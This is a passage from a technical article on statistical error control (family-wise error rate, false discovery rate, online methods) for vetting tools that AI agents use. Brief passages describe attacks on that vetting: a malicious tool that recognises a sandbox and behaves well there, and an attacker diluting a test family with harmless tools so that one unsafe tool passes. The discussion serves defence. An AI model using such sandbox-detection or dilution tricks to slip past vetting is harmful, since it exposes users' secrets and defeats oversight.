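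Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a short proof for Holm. By the same sum, all *N* unsafe tools have p-values above α/*N* with probability at least 1 − α. If they do, then as long as Holm has admitted only safe tools, at least *N* tools remain, so the current limit is at most α/*N* and no unsafe tool can meet it. Holm therefore never admits an unsafe tool.

The proofs for Bonferroni and Holm don't depend on how the p-values are related, so they hold even if one attacker wrote ten of the tools with the same trick. The FDA describes both methods as "assumption-free", in contrast to Hochberg's method. Hochberg's method works from the largest p-value down and admits at least as many tools as Holm, but it can exceed the error limit for some negatively correlated tests. Bonferroni and Holm still need valid p-values, and no correction will stop a tool that can recognise a sandbox and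 behave well there.

### Testing in a fixed order

Angelopoulos and colleagues often avoid the correction by testing the settings in an order fixed beforehand. They test each setting at the full level δ and stop at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Testing in order suits the choice of a threshold for an action gate. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate thresholds, ordered from strictest to most lenient, and wants 90% confidence that the chosen one misses at most 1% of hazardous actions. If the gate catches every labelled hazardous action at some threshold, certifying that threshold requires 528 such actions with a Bonferroni correction and 230 with testing in order.

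Tools have no natural order of this kind. A registry could rank them by their publishers' records, but if a safe tool failed its test, the registry would also have to block every tool ranked below it.

### A fixed budget for an endless stream

New tools keep arriving at a registry, so there is no final *m* to divide by. Alpha-spending gives each test a share of α instead, with shares that add up to 1 over the whole stream. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use this rule for the *i*-th test:

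α*ᵢ* = α × 6/(π²*i*²)

The expected number of false rejections is at most the sum of these levels, which is α. The probability of at least one false rejection cannot exceed the expected number, so it is also at most α, however long the stream runs and however the p-values are related.

Tools vetted later face stricter limits and so need more evidence. At α = 0.05, the first tool has a limit of 0.03, the tenth 0.0003 and the 500th 0.00000012. To rule out a hazard rate of 0.1%, the first tool needs 3,492 clean trials and the 500th needs 15,915. With conformal p-values, the 500th would need more than eight million labelled unsafe cases. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) covers drug trials that new treatments can join at any time. Yao and colleagues find the power of plain alpha-spending unconvincing for the same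 reason, although they describe family-wise control as the usual requirement in trials meant to confirm that a drug works.

Tian and Ramdas's improved method, ADDIS-Spending, moves down the list of shares only when a p-value falls in a middle band, say between 0.25 and 0.5. It also multiplies every limit by the band's width, here 0.25. If 20 of the first 499 tools fall in the band, the 500th has a limit of 0.000017, about 140 times what the plain method gives. Most tools in a registry are probably safe and should have small p-values, so the gain could be large.

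ADDIS-Spending needs p-values that are independent, or that depend only on others nearby in the stream. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set violate this condition, and p-values for tools from the same author may too. Yao and colleagues face a similar problem in drug trials, where comparing several treatments with one control group makes the results dependent, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. Other methods replenish the budget after each rejection, but they generally control a more lenient error rate.

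### What the correction costs for 500 tools

For a batch of 500 tools, Bonferroni lowers the p-value limit for each tool from 0.05 to 0.0001. Excluding a hazard rate of 0.1% then takes 9,206 clean trials per tool instead of 2,995, or about 4.6 million for the whole batch instead of 1.5 million. The limit is 500 times stricter, but the number of trials only roughly triples, because each clean trial multiplies the p-value by 0.999. The trials needed per tool therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of tools.

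The correction is much harder to meet with conformal p-values. They cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of labelled unsafe cases, so a limit of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 such cases, and this number grows in direct proportion to the number of tools. The correction is therefore practical where a tester can easily repeat a test, but often impossible where labelled hazards are scarce. It is usually hardest to apply to an action gate, which cannot make a bank transfer 9,206 times to test whether it should be allowed.

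Even with enough labelled cases, an ordinary scanner would refuse most safe tools at a limit of 0.0001. In the earlier example of 490 safe tools and 10 unsafe ones, a scanner that clears 80% of the safe tools at a limit of 0.05 would clear only about 11% of them at 0.0001, if its scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups. False blocks would rise from 98 to about 437, while the average number of missed hazards would fall from 0.5 to 0.001. The stricter limit would therefore add about 680 false blocks for each additional unsafe tool it kept out.

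The correction is much stricter than it needs to be here. It divides the 5% limit by 500 tests, but only the 10 unsafe tools can cause a false admission, so the chance of admitting any of them is at most 10 × 0.0001, or 0.1%. A vetter who knew that at most 10 tools were unsafe could use a limit of 0.005 per test and keep the 5% guarantee. The same scanner would then clear about 228 safe tools instead of 53. But as Hemerik notes, people rarely know how many of their null hypotheses are true.

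Holm's procedure reduces the waste by raising its limit after each admission, but it doesn't help tools with equal numbers of clean trials, because they all have the same p-value, which has to meet the first limit of 0.0001.

A vetter can also divide the budget unequally, as the FDA allows for clinical trial endpoints if the shares are fixed in advance. Giving half the budget to ten essential tools raises their limit to 0.0025 each and roughly halves the limit for each of the other 490.

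### Allowing a few unsafe tools

Lehmann and Romano (*Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, 2005) argue that with tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, family-wise control leaves little chance of detecting any individual effect. Geneticists nevertheless accept a comparably strict threshold when they scan whole genomes. Lehmann and Romano propose capping the probability of *k* or more false rejections (the *k*-FWER), which raises the Bonferroni limit for each test from α/*m* to *k*α/*m*. At that limit, the expected number of false rejections is at most *k*α, so the probability of *k* or more is at most α.

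With *k* = 5 and 500 tools, the limit is 0.0005. The minimum number of labelled unsafe cases falls to 1,999, and the scanner in the example clears about 103 safe tools.

However, a guarantee that allows up to four unsafe tools is the wrong one if a single leak would be ruinous. A vetter could meet it by admitting any four tools without evidence. The looser guarantee may also add few findings. Hemerik tested 279 possible influences on house prices and found 36 with Bonferroni. Allowing up to four false findings added only one.

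### Which tests belong to one family

The discussion so far assumes that the family of tests is already defined. Lehmann and Romano say only that the choice of family "depends on the situation", and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) leaves it to the researcher and notes that it may not be obvious. Practice in biology varies. According to *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021), a family might reasonably be all the tests in one figure or all the tests in a paper, and researchers rarely group all the tests that bear on one question.

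For tools, the choice greatly changes the evidence required. The last row below uses the number of skills in the public registry study described earlier.

| Family | Limit per tool | Clean trials per tool to exclude a 0.1% hazard rate | Minimum number of labelled unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 0.05 | 2,995 | 19 |
| An agent with 20 tools | 0.0025 | 5,989 | 399 |
| An agent with 500 tools | 0.0001 | 9,206 | 9,999 |
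| A registry with 67,453 skills | 0.00000074 | 14,108 | 1,349,059 |

*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) raises the more basic objection that it is a fallacy to use a family's error rate to draw conclusions about an individual hypothesis. Testing 499 other tools does not weaken the evidence about a calendar tool. The objection is right if a company wants to know whether the calendar tool is safe, but a company that loads all 500 tools into an agent needs to know whether the whole set is safe, and for that the correction is appropriate.

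*Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a draft FDA guidance on trials that test several drugs or diseases together, generally recommends no correction for multiple testing across different drugs. It does recommend one across the different analyses of a single drug in a single disease. By analogy, the natural family for vetting is the set of tools in one agent, because any of them could expose the same secrets. Tools in unrelated agents are more like different drugs.

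The analogy fails when users choose their tools after the tests. Suppose a registry has 1,000 unsafe skills and tests every skill at 0.0025, the limit for an agent with 20 tools. On average, it will admit up to 2.5 of them. An attacker whose skill was admitted can then promote it, so the choice of an agent's 20 tools is no longer independent of the test results. Controlling the error rate over the whole registry would solve this, with the drawback shown in the last row of the table.

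Updates raise the same problem because each new version of a tool needs a new test. With monthly updates, 500 tools need 6,000 tests a year. A company could apply a new 5% limit each month, but if the months are independent, its chance of admitting at least one unsafe tool during the year could be as high as 46%. A vetter under pressure to approve more tools could also split 500 tools into ten groups and apply a separate 5% limit to each, which raises the overall limit to as much as 50%. The FDA guards against similar choices by asking companies to specify their endpoints and analyses before they see the data. A registry could likewise publish its families of tests in advance.

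### Capping the expected number of errors

Another reply is to cap the expected number of unsafe tools admitted instead of the probability of admitting any. This is the natural target if each unsafe tool does separate damage, because the expected loss is then the damage per tool times the expected number. Bonferroni and alpha-spending already keep that number at or below α. Holm may not, as Hemerik points out, because its limit continues to rise after a false admission, which makes further ones easier.

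Expected numbers of errors add up, so it matters much less how tools are grouped into families. Ten groups with a cap of 0.05 each have a combined cap of 0.5. For drugs, *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (2023) recommends using family-wise control within each trial, where any one false statement can lead to a wrong decision, and the expected number of errors across trials. With a 5% family-wise limit in each trial, at most 5 trials in 100 contain an error on average, whether or not the trials are correlated.

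The same arithmetic applies to a company with 100 agents. If it vets each agent's tools with a 5% family-wise limit, on average at most five agents will have an unsafe tool. But if all 100 use the same tools, that average could reflect a 5% chance that every agent has an unsafe tool at once.

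## The case for limiting the share of mistakes: false discovery rate control

Under family-wise control, a list with even one mistake is a failure, whether it has two items or two thousand. Benjamini and Hochberg argued that this is often too strict. In many problems, a false finding does less harm when more true findings come with it, so it makes more sense to limit the share of findings that are false.

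One of their examples is a company that screens chemicals for possible drugs. It wants as many candidates as it can get, and it will test each of them again. A few false leads do little harm, but too many would burden the second round of testing. Benjamini and Hochberg also described a case where family-wise control is the right choice. If a trial compares several new treatments with a standard one, and doctors will adopt only one of those declared better, a single false finding can make the decision wrong. An agent that picks one payment tool from an approved list runs the same risk.

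Controlling the false discovery rate can yield many more true findings than the Bonferroni method. In a simulation with 32 null hypotheses, all of them false, the Bonferroni method rejected 42% and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure rejected 65%. Benjamini and Hochberg also reanalysed a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for mortality was 0.0095, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033, so the Bonferroni method kept three findings and excluded mortality. Their procedure kept four, including the drop in deaths.

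### The procedure on ten tools

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or BH, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *i*-th a limit of α × *i*/*m*. It then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its own limit, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those before it. Here it is for ten tools at α = 0.05, with "this tool is unsafe" as the null:

| Rank | Tool | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Decision |
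|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calendar | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | admit |
| 2 | Unit converter | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | admit |
| 3 | Map search | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | admit |
| 4 | Translator | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | admit |
| 5 | Weather | 0.022 | 0.025 | yes | admit |
| 6 | Email | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | refuse |
| 7 | PDF reader | 0.060 | 0.035 | no | refuse |
| 8 | Web scraper | 0.210 | 0.040 | no | refuse |
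| 9 | File manager | 0.430 | 0.045 | no | refuse |
| 10 | Remote shell | 0.740 | 0.050 | no | refuse |

The weather tool is the last one within its limit, so BH admits the first five, including map search, even though it misses its own limit. Bonferroni and Holm would admit only the calendar, and uncorrected tests would admit six tools.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of admitted tools that are unsafe. If vetting admits every tool with a p-value of at most *t*, on average at most *m* × *t* unsafe tools get in. At *t* = 0.022, that is 0.22 tools, or 4.4% of the five admitted. Raising *t* to 0.041 to admit a sixth tool gives 0.41 tools out of six, or 6.8%, which is over the target. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure admits as many tools as possible while keeping this estimated share at or below α.

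An estimate is not yet a guarantee, but Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof for independent p-values. Take one unsafe tool, and let *r* be the number of tools that BH would admit if this tool's p-value were zero. BH admits the tool only if its actual p-value is at most α*r*/*m*, which happens with probability α*r*/*m*, and the list then has *r* tools. One unsafe tool in a list of *r* adds 1/*r* to the false share. Multiplying the two gives α/*m*, whatever *r* is. With *m*₀ unsafe tools among the *m* tested, therefore,

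FDR = α × *m*₀/*m*

The actual rate is below α unless every tool is unsafe.

### Related test results

Test results are often dependent. A trial usually measures all its outcomes on the same patients, and a scanner may judge many tools written by the same author. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that BH still keeps the FDR at or below α*m*₀/*m* under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher p-value for an unsafe tool must never make high p-values for the other tools less likely. Gao and Roquain (2026) explain in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* that conformal p-values that share a calibration set meet this condition. This gives BH an advantage over ADDIS-Spending, whose guarantee fails for such p-values.

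For every other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli run BH with α divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

This sum is 2.9 for ten tools and 6.8 for 500. In the example above, the correction would leave only the calendar, the same result as Bonferroni. It is probably stricter than most data require. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the dependence that makes it necessary in a closely related test as "quite bizarre". Ordinary data seldom have such dependence, although this is less reassuring if one attacker submits many of the tools.

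E-values don't need the correction. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduces the e-BH procedure, which sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *m*/(*k*α). It then admits the *k* tools with the largest e-values, rejecting the null hypothesis that each is unsafe. If it admits *R* tools, each has an e-value of at least *m*/(α*R*). Each unsafe tool among them adds 1/*R* to the false share, and 1/*R* is at most α/*m* times that tool's e-value. An unsafe tool's e-value averages at most 1, so the *m*₀ unsafe tools together add at most α*m*₀/*m* to the false share on average. None of these steps assumes anything about how the e-values are related, so the bound holds under any dependence.

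Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often give more power when their assumptions hold, and that converting p-values into e-values usually gains nothing. When a tool's sandbox trials are all clean, though, e-values require no extra trials, because a bet that the tool never does harm gives an e-value of exactly 1/*p*. BH and e-BH therefore admit the same tools. If 490 of 500 tools have clean records, each needs an e-value of 20.4. Excluding a hazard rate of 0.1% then takes 3,015 clean trials per tool, compared with 2,995 for a single uncorrected test and 9,206 with Bonferroni.

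FDR control can also sharply reduce the number of labelled cases needed, but only when many tools qualify together. With 99 labelled unsafe cases, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 0.01. Among 500 tools, BH can admit tools at that level only if at least 100 of them reach it. If few tools are likely to qualify, many labelled cases are still needed. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites a guideline of about 10,000 reference samples per hypothesis for 1,000 hypotheses and an FDR of 5%.

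### Estimating how many tools are unsafe

If half the tools are unsafe, BH at 5% has an actual FDR of only 2.5%. A vetter who knew the unsafe share, usually written π₀, could run BH at α/π₀ and use the whole allowance. Adaptive versions estimate π₀ from the p-values themselves. The best known uses an estimator named after the statistician John Storey:

estimated π₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (*m*(1 − λ))

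The p-values of unsafe tools are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should exceed λ = 0.5. Safe tools seldom have such high p-values. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore roughly estimates the number of unsafe tools.

In the ten-tool example, only the remote shell has a p-value above 0.5, so the estimate is (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4 and BH runs at 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. It now admits seven tools, including the PDF reader, which has a p-value of 0.060 and would fail even an ordinary test at 0.05.

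The adaptive procedure still keeps the FDR at or below α with independent p-values, and also with conformal p-values after a small change to the count. Gao and Roquain note that there is no consensus on λ. Their method takes the smallest estimate over many values of λ and multiplies it by a correction factor. In a simulated example where half the nulls were true, ordinary BH made about 100 rejections, and a refined version of their method made about 113.

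### Shortlists of items whose true status is unknown

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, combines BH with the predictions of any model. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe uses such as shortlisting drug candidates and choosing which language-model outputs to release without human review. The user trains a model on some of the labelled cases and keeps the rest for calibration. For each new item, the p-value is

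*p* = (1 + number of bad calibration cases that look at least as good) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* counts all calibration cases, good and bad, whereas the earlier conformal p-values used only cases where the null was true. The guarantee requires calibration cases and new items to be exchangeable.

The same method also works as an elimination process. Mix the new tools with the calibration tools, rank them all by apparent risk, and remove them one at a time from the risky end. After each removal, estimate the false share among the *m* new tools that remain:

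estimated false share = *m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 + unsafe calibration tools remaining) / (new tools remaining)

Removal stops when the estimate is at or below α. For example, with 999 calibration tools, 500 new tools and an α of 5%, removal would stop if 19 unsafe calibration tools and 200 new tools remained, since the estimate would be 500/1,000 × 20/200 = 0.05. Vetting would admit those 200 new tools.

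Ordinary conformal selection fixes the ranking in advance. Gui and colleagues' version lets the user retrain the model and reorder the remaining items during selection, as long as each change uses only information the method has already released. If human reviewers label the tools that drop out, their findings can improve the ranking of the rest.

### What FDR control cost in a search for model behaviours

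Google DeepMind has applied these methods to language and image models. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for patterns in another model's behaviour. One task was to find when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find prompts that make an image model draw cats of a certain colour disproportionately often. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

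Five heuristic methods, which relied on an agent's judgement without statistical tests, had FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. Madras and colleagues then had the agent propose patterns with half of the query budget. They used the other half to test those patterns on new queries, and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 0.1. This brought the FDR close to the target overall, although one method still had an FDR of 0.29 on an image task. They suggest that some of its hypotheses may have been badly formed. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

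Part of that loss may come from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If an agent allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 50, e-BH requires e-values twice as large as necessary. Madras and colleagues propose DISCO, which uses the number actually tested. The tradeoff is that DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its running e-value reaches a ceiling or it has been tested for a set number of rounds. In its standard form, DISCO also shows the agent only coarse bands of e-values when the agent chooses what to test next. On text tasks, DISCO made 7.1 verified discoveries per run on average, compared with 4.4 for a similar method without this adjustment. On image tasks, the figures were 6.9 and 4.1. There was almost no gain on a task about mirror symmetry.

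Testing each pattern separately, with no correction for the number of patterns, also did well. Its measured FDR was about 1%, and on text tasks it made slightly more verified discoveries than DISCO. But it exceeded its FDR targets in a simulation where real patterns were rare, which is when a correction matters most.

The study tested claims about behaviour, not tools. Nobody was trying to make a false pattern look real, whereas someone who writes a malicious tool tries to make it look safe.

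### Five hundred tools, ten of them unsafe

In the earlier example, 10 of the 500 tools are unsafe. Admitting all 500 without vetting would let in every unsafe tool and still meet a target of 5% FDR on admissions, because only 2% of the admitted tools would be unsafe.

BH does not exploit this, because it ignores the base rate. It estimates the number of unsafe tools admitted as 500 × *t*, as if all 500 might be unsafe. Even if it admits 490 tools, its p-value limit is 0.05 × 490/500, or 0.049, which is about as strict as testing each tool at 0.05. With the example scanner, which clears 80% of safe tools at a limit of 0.05, BH would settle at a limit of about 0.037. The actual FDR would be 0.05 × 10/500, or 0.1%, a fiftieth of the target.

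The adaptive version corrects this apparent waste, but it would usually admit every tool, including the unsafe ones. The count varies from batch to batch, but about eight of the 500 p-values would exceed 0.5, five from unsafe tools and three from safe ones. The estimated unsafe share is then (1 + 8)/250, or 3.6%, so BH runs at a level of 0.05/0.036, or about 1.4. No p-value can exceed 1, so every tool passes.

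A cap on the p-value limit prevents this. Gao and Roquain discuss such caps as a way to prove that some adaptive methods control the FDR, and they regard the possible loss of power as a drawback. In vetting, the cap has a more basic purpose, which is to require some evidence that each tool is safe.

| Rule | Largest p-value admitted | False blocks | Missed hazards | Share of admitted tools that are unsafe |
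|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0001 | 437 | 0.001 | 0.002% |
| BH | about 0.037 | 118 | 0.37 | 0.1% |
| Adaptive BH, capped at 0.05 | 0.05 | 98 | 0.5 | 0.13% |
| Adaptive BH, no cap | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2% |

Conformal selection has the same weakness, because its calibration set reflects the base rate. If 20 of 999 calibration tools are unsafe and 500 tools are being vetted, the estimated false share before any removals is 500/1,000 × 21/500, or 2.1%. That already meets a 5% target, so the method admits all 500.

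A more sensible target would be well below the base rate, such as 0.1%. Ordinary BH is too strict at that target and would clear only about 56 safe tools, hardly more than the 53 that Bonferroni clears at 5%. With the adaptive approach, a vetter who knew that 2% of the tools were unsafe could run BH at 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, clear about 372 safe tools, and have an actual FDR of 0.1%.

With "this tool is safe" as the null, the FDR is the share of refusals that are mistaken. Because unsafe tools are rare, a 5% target is hard to meet, and the scanner from the example would catch only one or two of the ten unsafe tools. If a refusal only sends the tool to a human reviewer, a much higher target is reasonable. At 50%, BH would flag about 11 tools, about six of them unsafe. The right target depends on how much effort a mistaken refusal wastes, as it does with false leads in drug screening.

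### Diluting the list

Suppose a registry vets 20 payment tools, and one has a p-value of 0.04. In a family of 20, BH admits that tool only if at least 16 tools have p-values that low. If the registry adds 480 unit converters with p-values close to zero to the family, the payment tool's limit becomes at least 0.05 × 481/500, or 0.048. BH then admits the tool, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed. An attacker could upload hundreds of harmless tools to loosen the limit for one malicious tool.

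The natural remedy is to test payment tools as a separate family. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that controlling the FDR at some level in each of several families also controls it at that level overall, provided the families are large and do not consist only of true nulls. In vetting, the second condition means that each family must contain some safe tools. Otherwise the guarantee can fail. If ten independent families contain only unsafe tools and each is tested at 5%, there is a 40% chance of admitting at least one tool, and every admitted tool would be unsafe.

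A similar problem arises after vetting, when someone uses only part of the list. If four of 400 admitted tools are unsafe, the false share is 1%. But if all four are among the eight tools that can move money, half of those eight are unsafe. FDR control for the full list gives no guarantee about the false share in this smaller group, even though it may be the group that matters most.

E-values let a user choose a subset afterwards. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), FDR control holds for any chosen set of *S* hypotheses if each has an e-value of at least *m*/(*S*α). The corresponding rule for p-values does not guarantee this. A user who wants ten of the 500 tools at a 5% FDR would need an e-value of at least 1,000 for each. With clean trials and a hazard rate of 0.1%, that takes 6,905 trials per tool, more than twice as many as for the long list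 but fewer than with Bonferroni.

### Mistakes of different sizes

The FDR counts a weather tool that leaks the user's city the same as a tool that steals passwords. A weighted FDR instead divides the total weight of the false admissions by the total weight of all admissions. Suppose vetting admits 480 converters and 20 payment tools, and one payment tool is unsafe. The ordinary false share is 0.2%. If each payment tool gets weight 1 and each converter gets 0.01, the weighted share is 1/24.8, or about 4%. Such weights also reduce dilution, because easy tools add little to the denominator.

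*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) replaces the count of errors with a loss between 0 and 1 for each item. The method can limit the average loss per accepted item, which equals the FDR when every loss is either 0 or 1. It can instead limit the expected total loss of accepted items to α*m*. Bai and Jin recommend limiting the total when the risk budget is fixed and the average when only low-risk items should be accepted.

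Neither version removes the problem of a low base rate. Suppose nine of the ten unsafe tools have a loss of 0.01 and the tenth, which steals passwords, has a loss of 1. Admitting all 500 tools gives an average loss of 1.09/500, or 0.22%, so a limit of 0.5% would admit every tool, including the one that steals passwords. The total loss allowed also grows with the number of candidates unless the vetter lowers α to match. Calibration is also difficult because the most serious incidents may be too rare to appear in the labelled data.

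### Limits on the actual share

The FDR is an average over repeated batches, but a company usually cares about the batch it has installed. With an FDR of 5%, the chance that at least half of a list is false can be as high as 10%. If it were higher, those lists alone would push the average above 5%. Bad batches are worse when the tools are related, because vetting tends to miss their hazards together.

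*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) gives the user shortlists of different sizes, each with an estimate of its false discovery proportion. The user can look at them all before choosing, whereas ordinary conformal selection requires the user to fix a target in advance. The method guarantees that the actual proportion divided by the estimate averages at most 1. The estimates are therefore roughly right on average, but the proportion in any one list can still be higher than its estimate.

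Other methods cap the probability that the actual share of mistakes exceeds a limit. Zhu and Simeone describe a line of work that bounds the number of false discoveries in every possible subset at once. Bonferroni provides a crude version. With 95% confidence, no unsafe tool among the 500 has a p-value of 0.0001 or less. If 90 of the 100 tools that a company wants to install have p-values that low, at most ten of the 100 are unsafe, however the company picked them. But the example scanner clears only about 53 safe tools at that threshold, so for a list of 100 the company could usually conclude only that no more than about half were unsafe. Later methods give tighter bounds than Bonferroni.

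## The case for a running error budget: alpha-investing and other online methods

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs every p-value before it can give a decision on any tool. A registry that receives a few tools a day would have to keep publishers waiting until it had a batch, and an action gate has to decide on each action immediately. Spreading a fixed error budget over the stream allows immediate decisions, but, as *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) explains, the budget can only shrink, and the p-value thresholds fall towards zero with it.

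Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* (2008) proposed a budget that can also grow, because each test that ends in a rejection adds error probability for later tests. Michael Lindon of Netflix now recommends online error control as "the governance layer" for AI agents that run their own experiments. Such an agent uses each finding to choose its next experiment, so one false finding can misdirect much of its later work.

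### Eight tools in order of arrival

Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, restate Foster and Stine's rule. The vetter starts with a stock of alpha-wealth equal to αη, where η is a constant, usually 1 − α. For α = 0.05, that is 0.0475. Before each test the vetter chooses a limit α*ⱼ* for the p-value, using only the results of earlier tests. Then:

- if the test does not reject, the wealth falls by α*ⱼ*/(1 − α*ⱼ*)
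- if the test rejects, the wealth rises by α

The vetter may choose any limits that cannot push the wealth below zero. Suppose the null hypothesis is "this tool is unsafe", so that admissions are the rejections, and the vetter risks a quarter of the current wealth on each test. Eight of the ten tools from the Benjamini-Hochberg example might then arrive in this order:

| Order | Tool | p-value | Wealth before | Limit | Decision | Wealth after |
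|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web scraper | 0.210 | 0.0475 | 0.0117 | refuse | 0.0356 |
| 2 | Calendar | 0.001 | 0.0356 | 0.0088 | admit | 0.0856 |
| 3 | Unit converter | 0.008 | 0.0856 | 0.0210 | admit | 0.1356 |
| 4 | Email | 0.041 | 0.1356 | 0.0328 | refuse | 0.1017 |
| 5 | Map search | 0.017 | 0.1017 | 0.0248 | admit | 0.1517 |
| 6 | Translator | 0.019 | 0.1517 | 0.0365 | admit | 0.2017 |
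| 7 | Remote shell | 0.740 | 0.2017 | 0.0480 | refuse | 0.1513 |
| 8 | Weather | 0.022 | 0.1513 | 0.0364 | admit | 0.2013 |

The result depends on the order of testing. If the email tool and the remote shell had swapped places, the email tool's limit would have been 0.0480, and it would have been admitted with the same p-value of 0.041.

### What the budget guarantees

Alpha-investing controls a modified version of the false discovery rate, the mFDR:

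mFDR = E(*V*) / (E(*R*) + η)

Here *V* is the number of false rejections so far, and *R* is the total number of rejections. We can see why the rule works by tracking the quantity α(*R* + η) − *V* − wealth, which starts at zero.

Admitting a safe tool adds α to the first term and α to the wealth, so the quantity stays the same. Refusing any tool raises it by the payment, α*ⱼ*/(1 − α*ⱼ*). Admitting an unsafe tool lowers it by 1, but this happens with probability at most α*ⱼ*. For an unsafe tool the average change is therefore at least

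(1 − α*ⱼ*) × α*ⱼ*/(1 − α*ⱼ*) − α*ⱼ* × 1 = 0

The quantity never falls on average, and the wealth is never negative, so E(*V*) is at most α(E(*R*) + η). The proof assumes that each unsafe tool has at most an α*ⱼ* chance of admission, whatever the earlier decisions were. Aharoni and Rosset point out that this assumption is somewhat weaker than independence.

Foster and Stine acknowledge that mFDR is a weaker criterion than FDR. The mFDR is a ratio of two averages, whereas the FDR is the average of a ratio. Javanmard and Montanari warn in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) that the two can differ greatly when results vary a lot. Suppose a registry admits one tool, which is unsafe, in half of all months, and 99 tools, all safe, in the other half. The mFDR is about 1%, because on average 0.5 of 50 admitted tools are unsafe, but the FDR is 50%.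 A company that installs everything the registry has approved over several years may care more about the mFDR, while the FDR should matter to one that installs a single month's list.

### LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS

Javanmard and Montanari wanted a guarantee on the FDR itself, which, as they note in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), alpha-investing does not give in general. Their method, LORD, sets each limit by how long ago the earlier rejections happened. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it by paying more for every rejection after the first. The improved version, LORD++, has the limit

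α*ₜ* = γ*ₜ*W₀ + (α − W₀)γ₍time since first rejection₎ + α × (sum of γ₍time since rejection₎ over later rejections)

W₀ is the initial wealth, often α/2, and the γs are a decreasing series of shares that add up to 1. Each rejection thus releases a new allowance in ever smaller instalments, spread over a very long time. With the usual shares, the first 100 instalments add up to only about a fifth of it. The rule keeps this estimate at or below α:

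estimated false share = sum of all limits so far / number of rejections so far

This estimate is an online counterpart of the one in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and it is conservative in the same way, because it treats every tool as if it might be unsafe. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* simulated a research system that tested 2,000 hypotheses. Testing each at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%. An earlier version of LORD reduced it to about 1%, against a target of 5%, so much of the permitted error went unused.

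SAFFRON recovers some of it, as Storey's estimator does for a batch. It deducts a test's level from the error budget only if the p-value is above some λ, such as 0.5, and divides each deduction by 1 − λ. ADDIS also ignores p-values near 1, which helps if the p-values of true nulls tend to be larger than a uniform distribution would give. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, found that the two methods improve only slightly on LORD, and only when false nulls are common, typically more than half of all nulls. A registry with "unsafe" as the null meets that condition because most tools are safe, but an action gate that looks for rare hazards, with "safe" as the null, does not.

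### E-values for dependent tests

The FDR guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON need p-values that are independent, or positively dependent in the sense that Benjamini and Yekutieli defined. E-values allow weaker assumptions, as they do for a batch. A 2024 method called e-LOND works under any dependence. It admits a tool if its e-value is at least 1 divided by this limit:

limit = α × γ*ₜ* × (admissions so far + 1)

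An admitted unsafe tool adds at most 1/(earlier admissions + 1) to the false share. A tool is admitted only if its e-value times the limit is at least 1, so an unsafe tool contributes at most αγ*ₜ* times its e-value. An unsafe tool's e-value averages at most 1 and the γs add up to 1, so all the unsafe tools together contribute at most α on average.

The weakness of e-LOND is that the γs are fixed in advance, so it can't respond to what it has already spent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, replace them with a share of whatever budget remains:

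limit = share × (α − budget already used) × (admissions so far + 1)

This is e-LORD. Its adaptive version, e-SAFFRON, deducts from the budget only for tests with low e-values. Neither method adds to the budget after a rejection, but both multiply the limit by the number of rejections, which has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest a starting share roughly proportional to 1 divided by the expected number of tests, and use 0.005 for 500 tests. With that share and α = 0.05, the first tool needs an e-value of 4,000, which takes 8,290 clean trials to reach when excluding a hazard rate of 0.1%. If the method admits nearly every tool after a few early refusals, the requirement is lowest around the 200th tool, at about 4,000 trials, compared with 3,015 for the batch method, e-BH.

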